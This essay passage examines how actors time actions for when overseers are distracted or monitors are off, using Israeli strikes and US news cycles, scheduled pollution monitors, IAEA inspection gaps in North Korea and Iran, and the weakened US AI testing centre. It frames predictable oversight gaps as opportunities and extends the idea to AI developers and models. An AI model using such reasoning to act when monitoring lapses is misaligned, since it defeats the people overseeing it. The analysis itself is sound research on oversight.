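In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) used daily data to study the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They suspected that governments schedule unpopular operations for days when the public is paying attention to other things. The overseers in this case are the American press and the public and politicians who rely on it, whose support Israel wants to keep. Deciding when to launch an attack is similar to deciding when to expand territory, though an attack is not itself a territorial expansion.

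The study uses dates of deadly attacks by both sides from September 2000 to November 2011, recorded by B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation. For the later years, it adds United Nations records of the weapons and locations in Israeli attacks. The conflict killed 7,690 people in that period, 6,401 of them Palestinians. The main analysis excludes the three-week Gaza war of 2008–09 because the fighting was much heavier than usual, but including it did not change the main results.

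Durante and Zhuravskaya measured distraction by timing the first three stories on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news that were unrelated to Israel or the Palestinians. The two economists call this measure "news pressure". The programmes have a fixed half-hour slot, so long lead stories leave less time for other news.

An attack that makes the news takes airtime from other stories, so by this measure attacks would seem to fall on quiet news days even if nobody had planned it. The correction was to scale up the other stories' time to the full length of the programme. If a story about Gaza takes 5 minutes of a 30-minute programme and the three leading other stories take 10 of the remaining 25, those stories count as 12 minutes.

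A deadly Israeli attack had only about a 10% baseline chance of appearing in the news. Four more minutes of news pressure lowered that chance by 3.2 percentage points and shortened the time given to the conflict by a quarter. A planner who fears publicity therefore has some reason to wait until the news is busy.

Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before heavy news. When news pressure on the following day was four minutes higher, the probability of a deadly Israeli attack was 3 percentage points higher, or about 8% above its usual level, and the number of deaths was 21% higher. News pressure on the day of the attack made almost no difference once the following day's pressure was taken into account.

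A story about an attack is 20% to 30% more likely to appear on the day of the attack than on the day after. Analysts coded hundreds of television reports from NBC and CNN and found that reports on both days were equally likely to give the number of victims. Next-day reports, however, tended to be longer and were much more likely to include the victims' personal stories, interviews with their relatives and footage of funerals. Reporters need time to reach the scene safely, and families often bury the dead the next day. An army that wanted to avoid the most damaging coverage would therefore care more about the news on the day after an attack than on the day itself.

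#### Predictable events

Durante and Zhuravskaya next tested whether planners were choosing days when attention would be elsewhere. If so, the association should appear for events planners could foresee and disappear for events they could not, such as earthquakes.

They collected events from American political calendars published in advance, along with major sports events, and kept those that reliably filled the news, including general elections, presidential inaugurations, some primaries and the football World Cup. They dropped State of the Union addresses and party conventions because the speakers often discussed foreign policy, sometimes including this conflict. That left 159 days over eleven years.

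Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that Israel carried out deadly attacks on 53.2% of the days linked to these events and on 38.7% of other days. The linked days averaged 1.51 times as many victims. Over 159 days, the 14.5-point difference comes to about 23 extra days with a deadly attack in eleven years. This pattern is detectable statistically, but a journalist following the conflict might never notice it.

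After allowing for the season, the day of the week and recent Palestinian attacks, Durante and Zhuravskaya estimate the difference at 11 points. They also report that four minutes of predictable news pressure raised the probability of an attack by 24.5 points. This is the same result on a bigger scale, because the average event added only 1.8 minutes of pressure, and 11 × 4/1.8 is about 24. The 11-point figure better reflects the effect of a typical election or tournament.

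For comparison, the two economists identified 106 deadly natural and man-made disasters in the United States, which also filled the news but which Israeli planners could not have foreseen. Attacks were no more likely when these disasters occurred. If heavy news and heavy fighting had coincided for reasons other than deliberate timing, attacks would probably have been more likely during the disasters too. The estimates for disasters are less precise, so the lack of an association is weaker evidence, but the difference between disasters and scheduled events is statistically significant in two of the tests.

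An American election occupies the White House as well as television reporters, and an outgoing president may be less willing to put pressure on an ally. Israel might therefore have chosen those days mainly because the American government was slower to respond, and less because the press was distracted. The World Cup is harder to explain this way. The importance of funerals and next-day coverage also suggests that the press mattered, but in an election year the press and the government would often be distracted at the same time.

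#### Attacks that could wait

Some operations are much easier to postpone than others. Israel carried out targeted killings of militant leaders on 3.6% of the days in the sample, when it found an opportunity. The army considered these killings urgent because the target might disappear or be planning an attack. Four more minutes of news pressure on the following day raised the probability of a targeted killing by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points, and the probability of other deadly attacks by 3.9 points. If the two effects were actually equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 3.7% of the time.

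Durante and Zhuravskaya also expected planners to worry more about attacks that might kill civilians. They lacked good records of who was a civilian, so they used the type of weapon as one substitute. Attacks with missiles, shells and other heavy weapons killed someone 68% of the time, and their timing varied with the news. The timing of attacks with light weapons, such as live ammunition and tear gas, did not. The timing of attacks in densely populated areas and of attacks that caused deaths also varied with the news.

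These finer comparisons are less secure than the main result. The difference between heavy and light weapons is significant only at the 10% level, and the differences by population density and by whether anyone died are not significant even at that level. When the two economists added the same day's news to the models, the p-value for the comparison between targeted and other killings rose from 0.037 to 0.11, and the difference between weapons also lost its significance. They attribute this to a loss of statistical power, which is plausible because news pressure on one day closely resembles that on the next.

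The timing of Palestinian attacks showed no relation to American news. The estimates were close to zero and significantly different from the Israeli ones, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Coverage of an attack might turn Americans against Palestinian groups but attract recruits and money elsewhere, which gave the groups less reason to attack when the press was distracted. Several independent factions carried out the attacks, which would also have made the timing harder to coordinate.

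#### How much to trust the result

The main association held up when Durante and Zhuravskaya allowed for Jewish and Muslim holidays, for example, or dropped any one Israeli or American administration. Their first draft, from February 2015, also reported that Israel timed its attacks only after the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that ended in February 2005. They explained that heavy fighting had left the army no freedom to choose its days. The May 2016 revision found no significant difference between the two periods. The data therefore did not support the explanation, though it was plausible and would have fitted the later finding about urgent operations.

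Russian troops entered Georgia on the opening day of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and Silvio Berlusconi's government freed hundreds of corrupt politicians by decree on the day Italy reached the 1994 World Cup final. The paper's first draft described such timing as "hardly a coincidence". The revision described it as suspicious, since a single case can support little more than suspicion.

Remarks by Major General Moshe Ya'alon offer some direct evidence of motive. In 2002, shortly before he became Israel's chief of staff, he told a symposium on the army and the press, "We schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily." He described such considerations as second nature. Although he was discussing the time of day and not American elections, his remarks make it more plausible that planners also considered those elections when choosing dates.

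Durante and Zhuravskaya lacked the data to tell whether busy news days led to additional attacks or only changed their timing. Israel might have moved an operation it had already planned from a quiet news day to a busy one, leaving the total unchanged. Or it might have decided each day whether to attack, and dropped an attack for good if coverage looked too likely. They calculated that if attacks were only moved, there would be about 12 a month with 25 deaths, however busy the news was. If Israel dropped them, a month of very heavy predictable news would bring 18 attacks and 85 deaths, and a month of very light news would bring 7 attacks and 20 deaths. They thought the truth was probably a mixture of the two.

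Moving an attack by a day or two may affect little besides news coverage. But if press inattention leads to attacks that would otherwise never have happened, then an attentive press saves lives.

Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, found a similar pattern in a much less violent setting when they applied the idea of news pressure to executive orders, which American presidents can sign without a vote in Congress. Presidents were more likely to sign orders on the eve of days when other stories dominated the news, but only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress and was likely to criticise them. Again, only predictable news mattered. An order usually has the same legal effect whichever day a president signs it, so a president loses almost nothing by waiting for a busy day.

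### Days when the monitors are off

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-pollution monitors have run only one day in six, on a schedule that anyone can look up in advance. Unlike busy journalists, who can still notice an attack, a monitor records nothing when it is switched off. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to examine air quality on the five days in six when these monitors were off.

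Air pollution in monitored areas fell on days when the monitors were on and returned to normal when they were off. The average difference was under 2%, but it was larger when an area was at risk of exceeding the legal limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them were helping to keep the official readings low.

Running the same monitors on secret, randomly chosen days would cost about as much, and factories would not know which days were unmonitored. A factory would face a one-in-six chance of measurement every day, instead of certain measurement on one day and no measurement on the next five. An inspector who can visit only once has to keep the date unpredictable for the same reason.

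On 26 March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it generally would not seek penalties from companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. In *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, Persico and Johnson (2021) compared counties with many industrial sites that handle toxic chemicals with counties that had fewer, before and after the announcement. Air pollution rose in the counties with more of these sites relative to the others.

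This comparison removes anything that affected all counties equally, such as a national fall in air travel, but not things that affected industrial counties differently. Lockdowns changed driving, electricity use and factory output in the same weeks, and places with heavy industry may have kept more people at work. Zou's evidence is stronger because the monitors switch on and off hundreds of times in the same place, on a regular one-in-six schedule that has no connection with a pandemic.

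### Predictable gaps and actions that can wait

The clearest effects come from cases where the actor knew about the gap beforehand and could choose when to act. Israeli planners knew American election dates months in advance, and they could postpone an ordinary air strike more easily than a targeted killing. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no sign of timing where either condition was missing, as with disasters and targeted killings. These two conditions are narrower than the five set out earlier for an opportunistic expansion, but data support them.

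Predictability matters because most actions take time to prepare. People can still use an unforeseen gap in scrutiny to release something already finished, or to issue a press release, which needs only a few hours' notice. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, wrote to her superiors that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". A long gap can also make up for a lack of warning, since a company that learns in March that oversight will be relaxed into the summer has weeks to change what it does.

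By that reasoning, American wars should have been good opportunities, since they often lasted for years and everyone could see them. But the evidence that dissatisfied states started more disputes during them rests on only 87 observations. The evidence may be thin because starting a military dispute is far riskier than running a furnace a little harder or moving an air strike by a day. The other side can shoot back, and the United States may retaliate once its war is over. The most convincing results all concern small adjustments by actors that were going to act in some form anyway.

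The timing of an election or a one-in-six schedule is also unlikely to be related to the actor's own needs. But an American war may start because of the same tensions that make other countries fight, and a civil war may be what the neighbours are fighting about. In those cases, more activity while a rival or overseer is occupied is weak evidence of opportunism, even with many observations.

The source of the data also matters. If the overseer keeps the only record of expansions, it may record fewer of them while distracted, even as the real number rises. A regulator that lost half its inspectors, for example, would probably report fewer violations the following year. Durante and Zhuravskaya took their attack dates from human rights workers on the ground rather than from the American networks whose attention they were measuring, and Zou used satellite data rather than the monitors' readings.

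The researchers did not directly observe actors deciding to expand because they expected less resistance. They inferred this mainly from timing, and partly from remarks such as Ya'alon's. The studies also don't track lasting gains in territory or capability. An air strike is over in minutes, smoke disperses, and many militarized disputes leave the border unchanged. An actor that takes an island or trains a more powerful AI model keeps the gain after the overseer's attention returns. It therefore has more to gain from choosing its moment well, but the overseer also has more reason to retaliate later. These studies don't show which effect matters more.

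The 175 attempts at conquest that Altman collected would allow a more direct test. Suppose the state holding the territory was seriously distracted one-fifth of the time, under a definition fixed before anyone looked at the dates. About 35 attempts, give or take 5, would then fall in those periods by chance. A count of 50 would be hard to attribute to chance. A count near 35 would suggest that most challengers paid little attention to whether the other side was distracted, although a few might have.

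## What happens when inspectors lose access: Iran and North Korea

The gaps in monitoring in those studies had outside causes, such as an election filling the news or a monitor being switched off on a published schedule. A government that hosts nuclear inspectors can create a gap itself by expelling them. North Korea did this in December 2002 and exploded a nuclear device less than four years later. Iran reduced inspectors' access in February 2021 and has kept them out of its enrichment plants since Israel and the United States bombed those plants in June 2025.

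### Safeguards as bookkeeping

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that states which have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. These checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A state declares how much material each plant holds, and then every later receipt, shipment and gain from production. Inspectors compare the books with what they can count, weigh and sample. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the basic sum:

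material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so every balance depends on earlier ones. If a site holds only fuel rods that inspectors can count, the difference between the recorded and measured stock should be zero. Gas and powder are harder to measure. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% for an enrichment plant, so a recorded stock of 120 kg might differ from the measured stock by a quarter of a kilogram even if nobody has taken anything.

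An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with cotton cloths and analyse the dust. Even a few particles enriched to 60% would contradict a plant's declaration that it has enriched nothing above 5%.

Between visits, cameras film the halls, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them. Together with the accounts, the cameras and seals give the IAEA continuity of knowledge, an unbroken inspection record from which it can calculate present stocks. An inspector can go home for a month without breaking the record, as long as the seals and cameras stay in place. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper from Purdue University and two American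 national laboratories, argues that the IAEA will have to rely more on such records as nuclear activities spread to new countries.

### Why a gap stays in the books

Suppose a plant can make up to 60 kg of enriched uranium a year. Inspectors watch it in year 1, lose all access and all cameras in year 2, and return for year 3 to find 150 kg. The operator declares that it ran the plant at half speed in year 2 and made 30 kg. The invented ledger below shows two versions of year 2, one in which the operator is honest and one in which it made 60 kg and moved 30 kg to a secret store.

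| Kilograms | Year 1 | Year 2, honest | Year 2, cheating | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Declared production | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Declared shipments | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stock according to the books | 120 | 150 | 150 | 170 |
| Stock that inspectors count | 120 | 150 | 150 | 170 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True production | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

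The accounts for year 2 balance in both versions, because the inspectors have to rely on the operator's production figure and they weigh the same 150 kg. The accounts for year 3 balance too. The inspectors can vouch for everything that has happened since they returned, but the secret store may hold anywhere from 0 to 30 kg, and ten more years of perfect inspections would not narrow that range.

Electricity bills, uranium deliveries and wear on the machines might narrow the estimate because they give some idea of how hard the plant ran, although the operator alone kept most of those records during the gap. The 30 kg ceiling also holds only if the inspectors know how many centrifuges the operator owns. If the operator built more in year 2 and installed them elsewhere, there is no firm ceiling.

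Nuclear material that stayed in its cylinders throughout the gap is easier to account for. If inspectors find every cylinder, remeasure the contents and get the same amounts as before, they know nobody has removed any.

The IAEA had a gap of this sort in its knowledge of North Korea's program even before 2002. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed spent reactor fuel, chemically separating about 90 grams of plutonium. IAEA samples suggested that it had done so more often than it admitted. The fuel rods still in its reactor at Yongbyon could have settled the matter, because their radioactivity would have shown how long each had been there. In 1994 North Korea unloaded them without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon for another eight years but never learned how much plutonium North Korea had made before inspections began.

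### North Korea, 2002–2006

The crisis over those fuel rods ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The IAEA put about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal.

In October 2002 an American delegation accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment as well. The Americans said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. In November the United States and its partners decided to stop the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced it would restart the reactor, and later that month it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The last of them left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, and by the end of February the reactor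 was running.

North Korea said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in January 2004 and saw that the storage pond was empty. Outside estimates of the plutonium in those rods were about 25 to 30 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough to make a bomb possible. North Korea unloaded another batch of fuel in 2005 and carried out its first nuclear test, a small one, on 9 October 2006.

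North Korea announced most of these steps, so outsiders knew that it was expanding, but they did not know by how much. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 before anyone had verified its stock of plutonium.

#### Did Iraq provide the window?

In the same months, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Congress authorised the war a few days after the American delegation left Pyongyang, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003, shortly before or during the reprocessing. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that North Korea moved because American forces were busy.

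The coastguard example shows how that could work. The neighbour held back if the chance of being noticed times the chance of a response was more than 20%. Expelling inspectors makes details harder to notice, but it also alarms everyone, which makes a response more likely. If it cuts the chance of being noticed from 80% to 30% and raises the chance of a response from 50% to 90%, the product is 27%, which is still above the threshold, so expulsion isn't worthwhile. If a war elsewhere keeps the chance of a response at 50%, the product is only 15% and expulsion becomes worthwhile.

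Iraq could have made this difference only if an American attack on Yongbyon was otherwise likely, which is doubtful. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the site in 1994, but it feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Seoul was just as exposed in 2003. American officials were also aware of the danger. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, said in December 2002 that American forces could handle both countries, and in March 2003 the United States moved two dozen bombers to Guam.

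The collapse of the Agreed Framework explains the dates better than the Iraq war does. North Korea announced the restart four weeks after the decision to stop the oil, and gave the lost oil as its reason. It broke the seals three months before American troops were fighting in Iraq. If it had only been waiting for a distraction, it might have held off until the fighting began, although it may have wanted to finish its preparations first. The enrichment effort also seems to date from the late 1990s, when no war in Iraq was expected and inspectors were still living at Yongbyon.

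The Iraq war may have frightened North Korea into moving faster. President Bush had named North Korea with Iraq and Iran as an "axis of evil" in January 2002. In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry said that accepting inspections had not spared Iraq from invasion and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent one. A government that thinks it will be invaded next has reason to hurry even if its enemy is fully alert. Without North Korean records of the decision, it seems most likely that the broken agreement led to the expulsion, and that the war may have hastened the reprocessing that followed, either by frightening North Korea or by giving it an opportunity.

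### Iran from 2021 to June 2025

In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began to drop its commitments exactly a year later and abandoned the rest on 23 February 2021.

That day Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. It dropped another rule, which required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the older version of this rule normally requires the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, by which time a plant may be almost finished.

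Iran said it was responding to American sanctions. In December 2020 its parliament had passed a law ordering the cuts to inspectors' access unless sanctions were eased. At first Iran left some cameras running but kept the recordings, offering to hand them over if the sanctions ended. The recordings were useful in bargaining only while inspectors could not see them. In June 2022, as the IAEA's Board of Governors censured it, Iran removed the monitoring equipment altogether. The IAEA says that, as a result, it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

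Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants, and went to the one at Fordow as late as 10 June 2025. They knew that Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three declared plants and how much enriched uranium the plants produced. Iran started enriching to 60% in April 2021, two months after it cut back monitoring and days after sabotage at its main enrichment site. Reduced monitoring does little to explain this large expansion, although the timing looks suspicious, because Iran did it openly at a plant that inspectors could enter, and they saw it happen. Iran may even have wanted the West to watch the stock grow.

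Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it made after February 2021 and did not install at those plants. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, uranium and a building. By mid-2022 the IAEA could no longer account for new centrifuges or ore concentrate, and it had no right under the Protocol to visit a suspicious building. Until June 2025 it could still check the enriched uranium, which is the most convenient starting material for a bomb. There is no public proof that Iran built a secret plant, but the IAEA could not have ruled it out.

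### Iran since the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July. Israel and the United States therefore caused the initial loss of access, and Iran has since prolonged most of it.

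The IAEA estimated the stock of enriched uranium gas on the day the attacks began.

| Enrichment | Stock on 13 June 2025 (kg) | Change since the previous quarterly report (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |

These figures are mostly measurements. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, so estimates of the last days' production account for less than 2% of it. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kg. That fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it chose to. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports his warning, with the caveat that Iran does not necessarily have a bomb. According to the IAEA's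 glossary, a state with every factory and process ready would need one to three weeks to turn such material into the metal parts of a weapon, and inspectors have now been without access to it for far longer than that.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on 13 June 2025 that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has declared none and has not sent the report its agreement requires on the damaged sites.

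Some access returned for a while. Inspectors were back at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station, by the end of August, and on 9 September Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming other inspections. By November, Grossi told the Board, Iran had opened almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, but inspectors had not entered any of the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. People might have been moving the uranium, guarding it or repairing the entrance. The agency asked to visit the site, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September.

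In June the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium. By 13 November, when it circulated its second report after that, the record had been interrupted for more than a year. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes the conclusion that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency was saying that it did not know whether Iran had diverted anything, not accusing it of doing so.

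CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in the tunnels. Grossi said in June that most people believed the 60% uranium was still near there, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iranian officials have said the bombing stopped enrichment. The damage at Natanz and Fordow makes that plausible, but no inspector has confirmed it.

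The IAEA says that it can never restore its knowledge of centrifuge production in Iran, but that its loss of knowledge about the uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". If Iran showed inspectors the uranium cylinders, they could weigh them and compare the results with the June 2025 figures. They might account for nearly all the material, unless bombs had destroyed some of it. They would still not know whether Iran had been enriching other uranium elsewhere, in centrifuges it made after 2021.

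### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the threat of more. According to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026), from a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, blamed the lost record on the countries that had bombed the sites when he spoke at the Board meeting in November. He also asked whether inspection findings could guide further strikes. He said Iran would judge each request separately. He claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations, but said it had not yet done so.

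Russia and China have backed Iran. In a joint statement reported in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*, the three countries make full inspections conditional on an end to the fighting, the removal of all threats and guarantees against new attacks. The IAEA replies that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend the agreement. The United States, France, Germany and Britain agree with the IAEA, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), and warn that inspections would mean little if each country could choose which duties to fulfil.

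Iran's fear is plausible. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, and the United States is offering $20 million for information about the programme. An Iranian general could reasonably prefer that the IAEA not know exactly where the uranium is, even though this sequence does not show that inspectors passed on secrets.

The danger to inspectors is a weaker reason for refusing access. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so nobody would have needed to enter a damaged tunnel. Iran still did not agree. The drawings might have helped someone to bomb the plant, or might have revealed something Iran wanted to hide. A state would refuse to say where its uranium was whether it had left it in a tunnel and feared another raid or had moved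 it to make a bomb.

### Gaps that the inspected party makes

The IAEA's glossary lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material. North Korea's expulsion of inspectors was a good warning of this, since reprocessing began within months. But North Korea was also responding to the loss of its oil shipments, and Iran's restrictions have often followed pressure too. Iran removed the cameras around the time of the Board's censure in 2022. It halted the Cairo agreement when United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025, and formally ended it after the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes.

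A state that wanted only secrecy would have little reason to time its restrictions to resolutions. The timing makes sense if the state wants to bargain, because the other side can see what access it lost through its last move and might regain by reversing it. But restrictions that Iran imposes to trade away later are just as useful for hiding centrifuges in the meantime, and Iran may not have decided in advance how it would use them.

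Which sites Iran opens is a better clue than the loss of access alone. Iran has admitted inspectors to the Bushehr power station, which has little to do with the missing uranium, but not to the sites where they could account for it. This shows that Iran can arrange a safe visit when it wants to, but not whether the closed sites conceal a new weapons effort or an old stock that it is afraid of losing.

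An unlocated uranium stock may protect Iran, because an enemy can't be sure of destroying what it can't find, but the same uncertainty also gives that enemy a reason to attack. President Trump has long insisted that he began the war in February 2026 to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. When the war began, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's uranium enriched to 60% for more than eight months.

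## AI developers and public oversight in the United States and Europe, 2025–2026

Iran and North Korea shut out outside inspectors, whereas the American government let go some of its own AI testers in 2025 and told the rest in 2026 to stop publishing. There is good evidence that the public can now see less of what AI developers are doing, but much less evidence that developers behaved differently as a result.

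### The losses, by date

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he left CAISI the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

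| Date | Change | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Many of the centre's employees lose their jobs | Capacity |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | A government shutdown sends home most of the Federal Trade Commission and stops most research at CAISI's parent institute | Capacity, for 43 days |
| April 2026 | The White House removes a new CAISI director within days | Capacity |
| May 2026 | CAISI deletes a notice of new testing agreements at the White House's request | Publication |
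| June 2026 | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | Publication |
| July 2026 | The next director resigns after three months | Capacity |

The 2025 departures from CAISI are hard to measure. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* reported that many employees had left by October, but gave no number. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report by Gold, put the staff at roughly 30, about a third of the number at CAISI's British counterpart.

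CAISI's budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores AI models, was tracking 143 models in October 2025 and 242 by November 2026, according to its *GPT-5 Pro*. With the same money and many more models to test, CAISI has lost capacity relative to its task. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman whose bill would give the agency $20 million a year, told the House science committee that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

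During the shutdown, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, kept only its commissioners and a few essential staff at work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, planned to stop most of its research. Some of CAISI's work could continue with money from outside the annual budget, so its testing may never have stopped entirely.

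CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a former Anthropic researcher who had been in the job for days, and Chris Fall took over. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported his exit on 20 July. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, adds that the Commerce Department gave no reason and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of CAISI. The agency can still run tests without a permanent director, but it has less influence when other departments disagree with it.

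### Testing in private

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold reports that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House thought it would conflict with a forthcoming executive order.

President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other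 trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval.

A week after the order, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources who said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The order itself contains no such instruction. CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* accordingly described the instruction as a pause. The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August, but CAISI was still publishing nothing in November.

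An agency that tests in private can still warn a developer or an official with the power to delay a release. The government may even learn more than before, since the order brings in the NSA, which has far more money and hacking expertise than CAISI. But the order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also examined biological and chemical risks. It is also unclear who hears CAISI's results. Gold reports that the White House told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings, which is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account. If Gold is right, CAISI might notice a dangerous model as easily as before but have more trouble getting anyone to act.

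The public may have lost less information about American models than the headlines suggested. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June (Budd, 2026) asking that CAISI be free to publish where possible, because outside researchers and businesses use its findings. He cites two evaluations, both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI published one on 30 September 2025, the day before the shutdown. The other, from May 2026, was the newest item on NIST's list of CAISI publications just before the reported halt. The list also includes pre-release tests of models run jointly with the British institute, but those date from before the change of name.

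OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities the same week Trump signed the order. A developer hoping to benefit from weak monitoring would have had little reason to ask for this. OpenAI may have preferred testers it knew to security officials who might delay its releases, but even that suggests it expected these new reviewers to be stricter.

#### Who CAISI answers to

By October the agency was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated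 Press report, said officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

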